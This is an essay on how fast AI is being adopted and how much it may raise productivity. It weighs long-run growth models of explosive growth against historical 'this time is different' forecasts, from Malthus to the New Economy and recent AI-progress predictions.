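By May 2026, 62 percent of American adults used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). That was three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, while Epoch's trends implied that reaching 50 percent would take 12 years. Nearly 90 percent of users reported using it every week, but only about a quarter, or roughly 16 percent of adults, reported using it every day.

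Use at work is harder to measure. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Eric Brown, 2026) describes three American surveys from the end of 2025 that put adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent. The lowest figure, from the Census Bureau, gives every firm equal weight, so a landscaping company with ten employees counts as much as a large bank. The middle figure is the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs. The highest comes from a Federal Reserve survey that weights firms by number of employees, so one executive's answer can represent thousands of people who never use AI.

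AI use is more common at large firms than at small ones. In the Census Bureau's October 2026 data, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8 percent of firms with 20 to 49 employees (charted in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

AI use within firms is patchy. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use AI for many tasks, but for a typical task, fewer than half of the people who do it use AI. Access alone cannot explain why the others don't, since their colleagues use AI for nearly the same work. Economists gave Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve a similar account in November 2026, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

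There is less agreement about whether people use AI more intensively than before. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of text OpenAI's systems processed per user may have grown up to 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024. Some of that growth may just reflect longer answers. A Pew survey found little change in how often people used chatbots between 2022 and 2024, while Gallup found that the share who used AI at least a few times a week rose from 11 to 19 percent between 2023 and 2025.

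### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on productivity. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Three of the four surveys were run with central banks. Most respondents were chief executives or finance directors, and they were unpaid, which gives impostors less reason to take part. The researchers asked these executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years and what effect they expected over the next three.

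Sixty-nine percent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity so far. The average gain was 0.29 percent over three years. Executives expected another 1.4 percent over the following three years, and those in the United States expected the most, 2.3 percent. The executives themselves used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

These executives' forecasts of their own sales and employment a year ahead have been fairly accurate, so there is reason to trust their knowledge of their firms. But this is little evidence of how well they can predict the effects of a new technology. Past enthusiasm for technology is a reason to discount their forecasts too.

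The survey could also miss very large gains. Executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every gain above 5 percent as 7.5 percent. If one firm in a hundred had doubled its productivity, the survey would understate the average gain by about 0.9 percentage points, three times the effect it found. New companies built around AI are also easy to miss, because only existing firms can be surveyed about the next three years.

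Later survey rounds suggest gradual progress. A revision in October 2026 added data from May to July and extended the survey to Canada, Mexico and South Africa. In these data, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports, a net 4 percent of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years, and firms in most countries expect generative AI to become less common. Larger productivity gains would then have to come mainly from firms that already use AI and learn to use it better. British firms now put the productivity gain over the past three years at about 0.5 percent, up from less than 0.3 percent in the earlier round, according to Bank of England figures in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026).

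The expected gain of 1.4 percent is almost 0.5 percentage points a year. If the executives are right, AI will be adding about as much to productivity growth within six years of ChatGPT's release as steam did at its peak, more than 80 years after Watt's patent. McAfee would then be right about the timing, but the gain would be far below the growth of 10 or 30 percent that some AI insiders expect.

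### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make measured productivity fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this effect the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, because the dip and rise trace the shape of the letter J.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, five of them stop producing goods and redesign the company's procedures around AI, so sales per worker fall to $95,000. The five are producing something valuable, but national accounts largely leave new procedures and training out of investment. In the third year the five return to production, and the new procedures make all 100 workers 10 percent more productive, so sales per worker rise to $110,000.

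Measured productivity has fallen by 5 percent and then risen by almost 16 percent. If statisticians had counted the redesign as output worth $100,000 per worker, productivity would have stayed flat for two years and then risen by 10 percent. Measured total factor productivity is also too high in the later years, because the statistics include the extra output but not the unmeasured capital that helps produce it.

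The J-curve is a reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed, although the figures would look the same if AI were achieving little. The effect is probably too small to hide a huge boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that, after counting unmeasured investment connected with computers, American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official level by the end of 2017. This large gap built up over decades, so the average error was well below one percentage point a year.

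Yotzov and colleagues' survey also shows few signs of a dip inside firms. A company that was moving many workers onto reorganisation should report that AI had reduced its sales per employee. But among firms that reported any effect, gains were more common than losses in all four countries. Most firms had probably not yet begun a reorganisation large enough to cause the dip.

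## Could AI change the rate of growth itself, and can history say how likely that is?

People who discount AI forecasts mostly argue from the last 150 years, when income per person in the richest economies grew by about 2 percent a year. The fourth objection is that this record comes entirely from one growth regime, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance of a new one. Similarly, someone who had only ever seen July temperatures could forecast August fairly well but not estimate the chance of snow.

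People who make this objection therefore look much further back. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output first grew faster than 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 percent around 1400 and faster than 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continues, growth will reach 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, within a few decades. These figures measure total output, which includes population growth, so they are not directly comparable with the 2 percent growth per person.

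### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and can use any invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. The second is that for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because families grew whenever there was more food. Population therefore grew in step with technology. Together, the assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

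Kremer's data fit this prediction well until recently:

| Year | World population | Yearly growth until the next estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

In Kremer's main regression, each extra billion people is associated with population growth about half a percentage point faster. On that basis, today's population of 8 billion should be growing by more than 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 1 percent. A fuller version of the model allows for this slowdown by assuming that people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

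Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But population may not fully explain the ranking. Davidson points out that Eurasia also seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia did.

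### How growth becomes infinite in the model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Without its random shocks and depreciation, the model comes down to two lines of algebra, where Y is output, Y₀ is output at the start and t is the number of years since then:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

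Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − s × B × t

Integrating the first line gives the second. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and the right-hand side of the second line falls by the same amount every year. It reaches zero after 1 / (B × initial growth rate) years, when 1/Y^B is zero and Y is therefore infinite.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about two thirds as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7 and the one after that 9.3, and infinitely many doublings fit into 63 years. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047.

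In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the same kind of calculation for world population. They projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which Kremer presumes was a joke. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

Real output can't become infinite, and Roodman suggests that three of the model's simplifications would fail first. The model treats invention and investment as instantaneous, while real factories take time to build. It fixes the share of output that people invest, though that share might change as growth sped up. It also leaves out the damage that production does to natural resources. When Roodman added such damage to a related model, output started to explode and then collapsed to zero. Roodman therefore takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest,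 and that output could surge or collapse.

Recent growth has been slower than the fitted curve implies. Under the formula, an explosion in 2047 implies that world output was growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median date for the explosion was 2031, or 2022 with another economist's estimates of ancient output. These dates depend on a trend that the world economy has been falling behind since 1960.

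### Steps instead of a curve

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads the same history as a few long periods of steady growth separated by jumps. The preferred version has three such periods:

| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

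If the next jump is as large as either of these, output will double every one to two and a half weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, the economy would become 67 million times larger in a year. Hanson acknowledges that this sounds fantastic, but says that forecasts of the earlier jumps would have sounded equally fantastic.

The forecast depends heavily on how many jumps there have been. In another version, which fits the data almost as well, Hanson splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps. The next doubling time could then be anywhere from about three weeks to four years. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year.

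Hanson tested both versions on data up to 1900. The version with the extra step predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version, which produced the estimate in weeks, predicted only 22-fold. It also predicts that the industrial economy will speed up towards doubling every 6.3 years, or about 12 percent growth a year, but no such speed-up has happened since Hanson wrote.

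### Three readings of the same history

Davidson sets out three ways to read this evidence. In the "standard story", people extrapolate the steady growth of the last 150 years and expect roughly similar growth until 2100. In the "explosive growth story", they extrapolate the acceleration of the last 10,000 years. The "ignorance story" is that growth has risen greatly before and nobody knows exactly why, so nobody should rule out another rise. From the raw data alone, Davidson would give more weight to the standard story for the near future and increasing weight to the explosive growth story for later decades.

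Davidson then offers a theory that covers both periods. Before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Then families in rich countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more people. AI that can do people's work would restore this feedback loop, because firms could use extra output to build more AI workers, which would produce more ideas.

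On this theory, people who expect explosive growth think the economy will go back to behaving as it did for most of history, when higher output led to a larger workforce. In that sense, Davidson writes, "this time will be the same", but he concedes that they also expect much better returns from AI research than the average research of the past century has produced.

The theory also makes it seem less likely that growth naturally settles at 2 percent. Davidson and Roodman both point out that growth models produce a constant rate only under very particular assumptions. Davidson thinks the most plausible explanation for steady growth is that a growing population supplied more and more researchers, who just made up for ideas becoming harder to find. If so, growth should slow this century without advanced AI, because population growth is slowing. The American record fits this explanation poorly,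 because population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person stayed remarkably steady.

### How good are the ancient figures?

Roodman assumes that people in 10,000 BCE lived on $400 a year each, and fills many later gaps by assuming that income rose in proportion to population. His early output figures are therefore derived mostly from population estimates. Those estimates are rough too, and Roodman puts their margin of error at 75 percent for the year 1. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*, called the standard output estimates for the years before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

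Kremer's partial answer is that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the link between population and growth, not create it. He adds that growth in prehistory must have been tiny, however wrong the estimates are. Roodman also found that the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050 when he shifted all the early output figures up or down.

That is a good defence of the claim that growth has risen, but not of the claim that it rose smoothly. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel disputes the second claim, partly because of radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. In his reply, Roodman agrees that growth may have risen in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. A smooth feedback loop would be a reason to expect growth to accelerate again once AI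 restored the loop, but a few separate jumps, each with its own causes, would give much less reason to expect another.

We can be certain that growth has sped up at least once, even without ancient GDP figures. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, puts American income per person at about 100 times the level below which people starve. At 2 percent a year, income grows 100-fold in about 230 years. If growth had been that fast for much longer, Americans' ancestors would have been too poor to survive.

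### From 3 percent to 30

Jones accepts that growth accelerated but thinks 30 percent growth is very unlikely. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the earlier acceleration. If growth rose from 0.3 to 3 percent, it rose tenfold, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. But if the earlier rate was 0.03 percent, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In all three cases growth rose by about 3 percentage points, and another rise of that size would bring it to only about 6 percent.

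Davidson replies by imagining two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and might do so again. The other says that only an extra 0.3 percentage points has any precedent, and that 3 percent growth would be crazy. The first economist turned out to be right. The example shows that expecting growth to rise by the same number of points as before can badly understate the next change. It does not show that expecting the same multiple is correct, since both rules are based on the same one or two cases.

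Jones also asks what 30 percent growth would mean in practice. The size of the economy is easier to judge than its growth rate:

| Growth per year | Output doubles every | Size after 15 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 11 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 46 times |
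| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 706 times |

Jones rounds the last figure up to 1,000. Even a 700-fold rise in 25 years would be seven times as large as the 100-fold rise that took people from the edge of starvation to modern America. Firms would have to replace most of their equipment every few years, and the owners of the old equipment would lobby to stop them. Some services would hardly improve with more machines. For example, doubling the number of self-driving cars in a city might not get anyone across town faster.

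In response, Davidson describes a route to rapid growth that needs few new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. Giving everyone the richer group's standard of living would raise output 100-fold, and doing that in 18 years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. Davidson thinks this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, but that is doubtful, because large houses and private planes for eight billion people would all have to be built, along with the runways. Much of what the rich buy is also other people's time or a good location, and AI can't increase the supply of good locations. The example works better for medical advice, tuition and legal help, which AI could supply to everyone.

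### Why did electricity and computers leave growth unchanged?

In 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI able to do most or all human tasks would cause explosive growth, which they defined as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu at 65 percent.

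Clancy observes that electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet none is visible on a chart of American growth. This could happen if, for example, machines took over 1 percent of the tasks involved in invention each year, freeing 1 percent of the workforce to help with the rest, while new ideas also became 1 percent harder to find. The two effects would cancel out, and growth would stay at 2 percent. For growth to speed up, automation would have to become much faster or complete, as in Jones and Tonetti's account of production.

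Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth probably requires one or the other, and expects AI to provide it. Electricity and computers did not replace people in general, so they did not change how the economy gets its workers and inventors. Earlier automation also took over work in small pieces, and engineers had to redesign factories around each one. A single AI model can learn many tasks at once, and companies can speed this up by buying more computing power.

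Besiroglu adds that automation could raise output 10-fold or 100-fold even if AI could only ever do three-quarters of all tasks. Spread over 20 years, a 10-fold gain is growth of 12 percent a year and a 100-fold gain is 26 percent. Only the 100-fold gain would count as explosive, and over 40 years neither would. The two researchers therefore agree on more than their probabilities suggest. Both think the outcome depends on the speed of automation, which cannot be determined from the history of electricity.

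### Are the growth models too fragile?

Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) criticizes the growth models rather than the history. In these models, growth can continue forever if doubling all the machines and AI workers exactly doubles output. If output slightly less than doubles, growth eventually fades, and if it slightly more than doubles, output heads for infinity. Hammond thinks nobody can measure the economy precisely enough to know which case is true. He expects the returns from adding AI researchers to shrink towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

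This criticism also applies to the sceptics' forecasts, since steady 2 percent growth needs an equally delicate balance. The models of explosive growth are less fragile than Hammond implies, because AI workers would also produce ideas that make all other inputs more productive. Hammond acknowledges that Erdil and Besiroglu still get explosive growth when the returns to machines and AI workers alone are well below that balance. But Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an estimate of research returns from a period when people did the research.

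Hammond also argues that demand would limit growth. People are the final buyers of what an economy produces, and they have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse. But GDP includes investment, so a boom in building machines would count as growth while it lasted. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect a boom to end than to think one could not start.

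Hammond expects a temporary speed-up in growth, possibly a dramatic one, rather than explosive growth. This view draws on the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. The yearly amount rarely changes. Philippon finds changes in British data in the late 1600s and around 1830, and one in American data around 1930, after the spread of electricity. Hammond expects AI to cause another such change.

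### What the GATE model needs

Epoch AI's GATE model shows what a model needs to produce explosive growth without ancient data. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, AI does more tasks, output rises, and part of that output is invested in more AI. In the model, a single imaginary planner makes all the world's investment decisions to maximise the value of people's consumption over time.

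In the GATE model, economic growth can pass 20 percent long before AI has automated everything. Epoch AI tried to slow that growth by adding uncertainty for investors, giving AI developers only part of the benefit of their research, and preventing displaced workers from changing jobs. With all three changes, growth was still 12 percent once AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

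However, the planner invests far more than real investors do. In the default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. The planner invests so much because AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year. Real investors don't know whether AI will be able to do that work or who will receive the profits. The simulation also produces growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely.

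GATE also leaves out the time firms need to adopt new technology and the robots they need for physical work. But it omits all productivity growth outside AI too, and including that would raise its forecasts. Epoch AI concludes that people who are nearly certain explosive growth will happen, or nearly certain it won't, are overconfident. GATE is useful for working out what would follow from fast automation, but not for predicting whether it will happen.

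### What two or three cases can support

The simplest way to turn this history into a probability is to count past regime changes and assume that the next is equally likely at any time. The answer depends mainly on the unit of time:

| How to count | Changes so far | Chance of another by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| By years since 10,000 BCE | 2 in about 12,000 years | about 1% |
| By doublings of world output | 2 in about 26 doublings | about 26% |
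| By years since 1600, using Philippon's smaller breaks | 3 in about 420 years | about 41% |

The first two rows count the same changes, the arrivals of farming and industry. Counting by doublings gives a much higher chance than counting by years because the economy now doubles in about 20 years instead of centuries, so it should double about four more times by 2100. Doublings are the better unit if new regimes begin when the economy becomes large or advanced enough, as Hanson suggests, but years are better if new regimes depend on rare accidents of history. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

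Past changes in growth are also little guide to the size of the next one. Another rise of 3 percentage points would bring growth to about 6 percent, while a tenfold rise would bring it to 30 percent. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy would double every few weeks. Philippon's breaks are more frequent but much smaller, and none brought growth close to 10 percent.

The long record is therefore enough to reject a forecast that puts the chance of a new growth regime near zero only because growth has been steady since 1870, but it can't support a particular date or rate. Davidson estimates a chance of more than 10 percent that explosive growth happens this century. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI would make growth explosive. Both numbers are judgements about AI rather than counts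 of past changes in growth, and the history of farming and steam can't supply better ones.

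## How did earlier claims that "this time is different" turn out?

People have also expected earlier technologies to make past experience irrelevant, and economists can compare those claims with what followed. A fair comparison also includes people who trusted the past and were wrong, because a forecaster deciding whether to discount an AI forecast could rely on past experience too little or too much.

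### Which claims people remember

Nobody has a complete list of claims that "this time is different," so anyone who counts them has to rely on the famous ones. Writers keep repeating bold forecasts that failed because they are entertaining, but people forget that anyone doubted the ones that came true, which soon sound obvious. Suppose 20 of 100 claims that a technology would transform the economy were right. If people remember 40 of the 80 failures but only 5 of the 20 successes, the success rate among the claims they remember is 5 in 45, or 11 percent, instead of 20 percent.

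Two collections of recent AI forecasts show how much the choice of cases matters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the website considers the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. A month later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress.

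Both results can be right. The predictions that get the most attention are usually extreme, so they would do badly even if ordinary forecasts were too cautious. Todd drew largely on panels and surveys, which put the same question to many people before anyone knows which answers will be memorable. But someone still chose the questions, and 18 months is a short period.

The historical cases below are also famous, so their success rate is a poor base rate. They still show what kinds of mistakes people made.

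### Malthus and Ricardo

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that ordinary people could never stay far above subsistence for long. An unchecked population would double every 25 years, while farmers could at best increase the food supply by its original amount in the same time. After a century there would be 16 times as many people but only five times as much food. Hunger, disease and late marriage would keep the population from growing that much, but any rise in wages would be temporary. David Ricardo reached a similar conclusion in 1817. He argued that a growing population would have to farm worse and worse land, so food would become more expensive, rents would rise, profits would shrink and investment would eventually stop.

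Neither gave a date. Both relied on a pattern thousands of years old, in which better technology led to more people rather than richer people. They were writing during the Industrial Revolution, which ended that pattern. The population of Great Britain more than tripled between 1801 and 1901, and people were much richer by the end.

The change was hard to see at the time. Steam power added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose, and began to keep pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. An economist who checked Malthus's forecast in 1830 might well have judged it correct. The case supports the fourth objection, because a very long record turned out to be a bad guide, but it also supports the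 view that new technology takes decades to pay off.

### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about three revolutions, in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), argued that past experience no longer applied because such systems could produce almost unlimited output with little human help. It said a durable machine could cost as little as a third of the annual wages of the worker it replaced, and cited the Secretary of Labor's statement that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma.

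The committee expected these changes to force radical public measures "in the very near future", though it set no deadline. American output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee expected even faster growth after that.

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress the same year, and Robert Solow was one of its 14 members. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that machines were about to make jobs obsolete. It concluded that technology had been changing faster in recent decades, but that a sharp break had not occurred and was unlikely in the next ten years.

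The commission looked at output per hour for signs of a revolution. Output per hour had grown by about 2 percent a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, but much of the increase came from farming. Outside agriculture, growth had risen only from 2 to 2.5 percent. The commission also found that major discoveries could take 14 years to reach the market and another five to have a large economic effect. Any technology that would matter much by 1976 should therefore already have been in commercial development.

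The two groups also disagreed about whether machines caused unemployment, as the committee believed, or weak demand did, as the commission believed. The commission calculated that unemployment would not have risen between 1953 and 1960 if output had grown 0.4 percentage points faster each year. After the government cut taxes in 1964, unemployment fell from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent, as the commission's explanation implied it would.

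Productivity growth slowed. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2001) estimates that the trend in American output per hour outside farming grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, but by 1.4 percent a year from 1974 to 1981. The commission was right that no boom was coming, but it had thought technical change might speed up further, and it did not foresee the slowdown. Relying on past growth gave a more accurate forecast than predicting a new era, but that forecast was still too optimistic.

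### The rise that forecasters missed

Solow made his remark about computers in 1987, 21 years after he signed the commission's report. Productivity had been growing slowly since 1973, and many economists expected this to continue. In early 1996 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, projected that output per hour would grow 1.2 percent a year through 2002. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, note that this projection extrapolated from recent experience, since growth had averaged 1.4 percent from 1973 to 1995. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder estimated a trend of 1.1 percent in 1997.

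Productivity then grew by about 3 percent a year from the end of 1995 to 2000, according to the *Economic Report of the President* (2001). Over five years, growth at that rate raises a worker's hourly output by 16 percent, compared with 6 percent at 1.2 percent a year. The forecasters had relied on a long-run average just as it was changing, and this kind of structural break causes the largest forecast errors.

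Early data made the change harder to spot. The first estimates showed annual productivity growth falling from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). In the revised data, it rose from 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Statisticians also raised their estimates for the years before the boom. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) gives average growth between 1989 and 1995 as 0.89 percent in the data available in 1996, 1.40 percent in the 2000 data and 1.51 percent in the 2026 data. Some of this increase reflects a decision in 1999 to count software as investment, so the earlier figures were not simply mistakes.

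Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, did not believe the early productivity figures. Companies were telling the Fed that computers had made them much more efficient, so Greenspan asked the staff to examine decades of data. According to Fortune (2026), the staff found that productivity in services such as shops and law firms had supposedly fallen for years, despite strong competition and heavy investment in technology. In a 2004 speech quoted in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*, Greenspan recalled that orders for high-tech equipment had picked up even earlier, in 1993, when the economy was sluggish, which suggested that managers expected high returns from the equipment.

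In September 1996, Greenspan persuaded colleagues not to raise interest rates. Fed staff thought that unemployment below about 5.5 to 6 percent would push up inflation, but by December 1997 unemployment had fallen to 4.7 percent and inflation was still low.

Greenspan is the best example of someone who correctly set past experience aside, but his claim was narrower than many retellings suggest. The American Prospect argues that the real dispute was over how far unemployment could fall, not how fast the economy could grow. Greenspan was also lucky. The Congressional Budget Office points out that weak economies abroad and a strong dollar reduced import prices, which helped keep inflation down. And he had noticed a change that was already under way, which is easier than predicting one before companies have seen any gains.

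### The New Economy

By January 2001 official forecasters had become optimistic. The *Economic Report of the President* announced a New Economy, in which information technology, changes in how companies were run and government policy reinforced one another. The Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year projection of annual GDP growth from 2.1 percent in 1997 to 3.0 percent in 2001, and the private forecasters in the Blue Chip survey raised theirs from 2.3 to 3.3 percent. About 0.3 points of the increase came from counting software in GDP. The budget office also expected output per hour to grow by 2.7 percent a year until 2011.

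Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known sceptic. According to Dollars & Sense's *Is the "New Economy" More Productive?*, he thought people's limited time would hold back the gains, because they couldn't type, read or think much faster than two decades earlier. But he kept raising his estimate of trend productivity growth, from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003.

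At first the optimists seemed to be right. Productivity growth normally falls in a recession, but it rose during the one in 2001. In October 2005 Anderson and Kliesen reported that forecasters had underestimated the acceleration in productivity for a second time, even after raising their projections.

The productivity boom was already ending. Sprague (2021), in *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, dates the start of below-average growth to 2005. The Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021) quotes Sprague's estimates that the contribution to growth from giving workers more capital rose from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points a year between 1997 and 2005, then fell back to 0.7. That decline accounted for 34 percent of the slowdown, which implies that productivity growth fell by about 1.8 percentage points.

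Economists disagree about why productivity growth slowed. John Fernald, a Federal Reserve economist, found in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* that the slowdown came before the recession, mainly in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. In his account, computers provided nearly a decade of exceptional gains, and then productivity growth returned almost to its pace of 1973 to 1995.

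Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald’s Calculations than He Does* (2014) puts more of the blame on the financial crisis. Fernald estimated that the output the economy could sustain grew by 3.2 percent a year from 2003 to 2007, almost exactly what the Congressional Budget Office had projected, and by only 1.45 percent a year after that. But sustainable output also depends on the size of the workforce, so these figures don't show how much productivity growth had already slowed by 2007.

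The ten-year forecasts made in 2001 were much too high. American GDP grew by about 1.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. The projections assumed that most of the gain in growth would last. The *Economic Report of the President* had acknowledged that productivity might instead rise to a higher level and then return to its old trend, which is close to what happened. Forecasters gave too much weight to the previous five years of fast growth, after extrapolating from two slow decades in 1996.

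### Automation forecasts of the 2010s

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They argued that earlier experience was a poor guide because machine learning let computers do tasks that followed no fixed routine, such as driving or reading handwriting. Frey now expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did.

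Many people took the 47 percent as a forecast of unemployment. American employers instead added about 20 million jobs over the next ten years, which refutes that forecast. The job growth does not refute the estimate itself, which concerned what machines would be technically able to do, not how many jobs would disappear. The estimate's longer deadline is also still open.

Carmakers set firmer deadlines. In 2016 Ford promised fully autonomous cars for ride-hailing services by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Both companies missed those dates, and Ford gave up its self-driving venture in 2022. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate, driverless vehicles would have added little to productivity growth even if they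 had arrived on schedule.

Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training radiologists, forecasting that AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans within about five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 as a miss. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about jobs.

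Productivity growth was weak throughout the 2010s. But none of these forecasters predicted a figure for it, so their mistakes are only indirect evidence about growth forecasts.

### Recent forecasts of AI progress

By contrast, forecasts made since late 2024 have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd predicted faster progress than most but was still too cautious on several measures.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
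|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

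Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, but in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

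Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that people would have forecast well by expecting whatever leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months. Events have also moved at only 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

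Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Kahneman and Tversky's formula would give a similar discount, but this time the undiscounted forecast would have been better.

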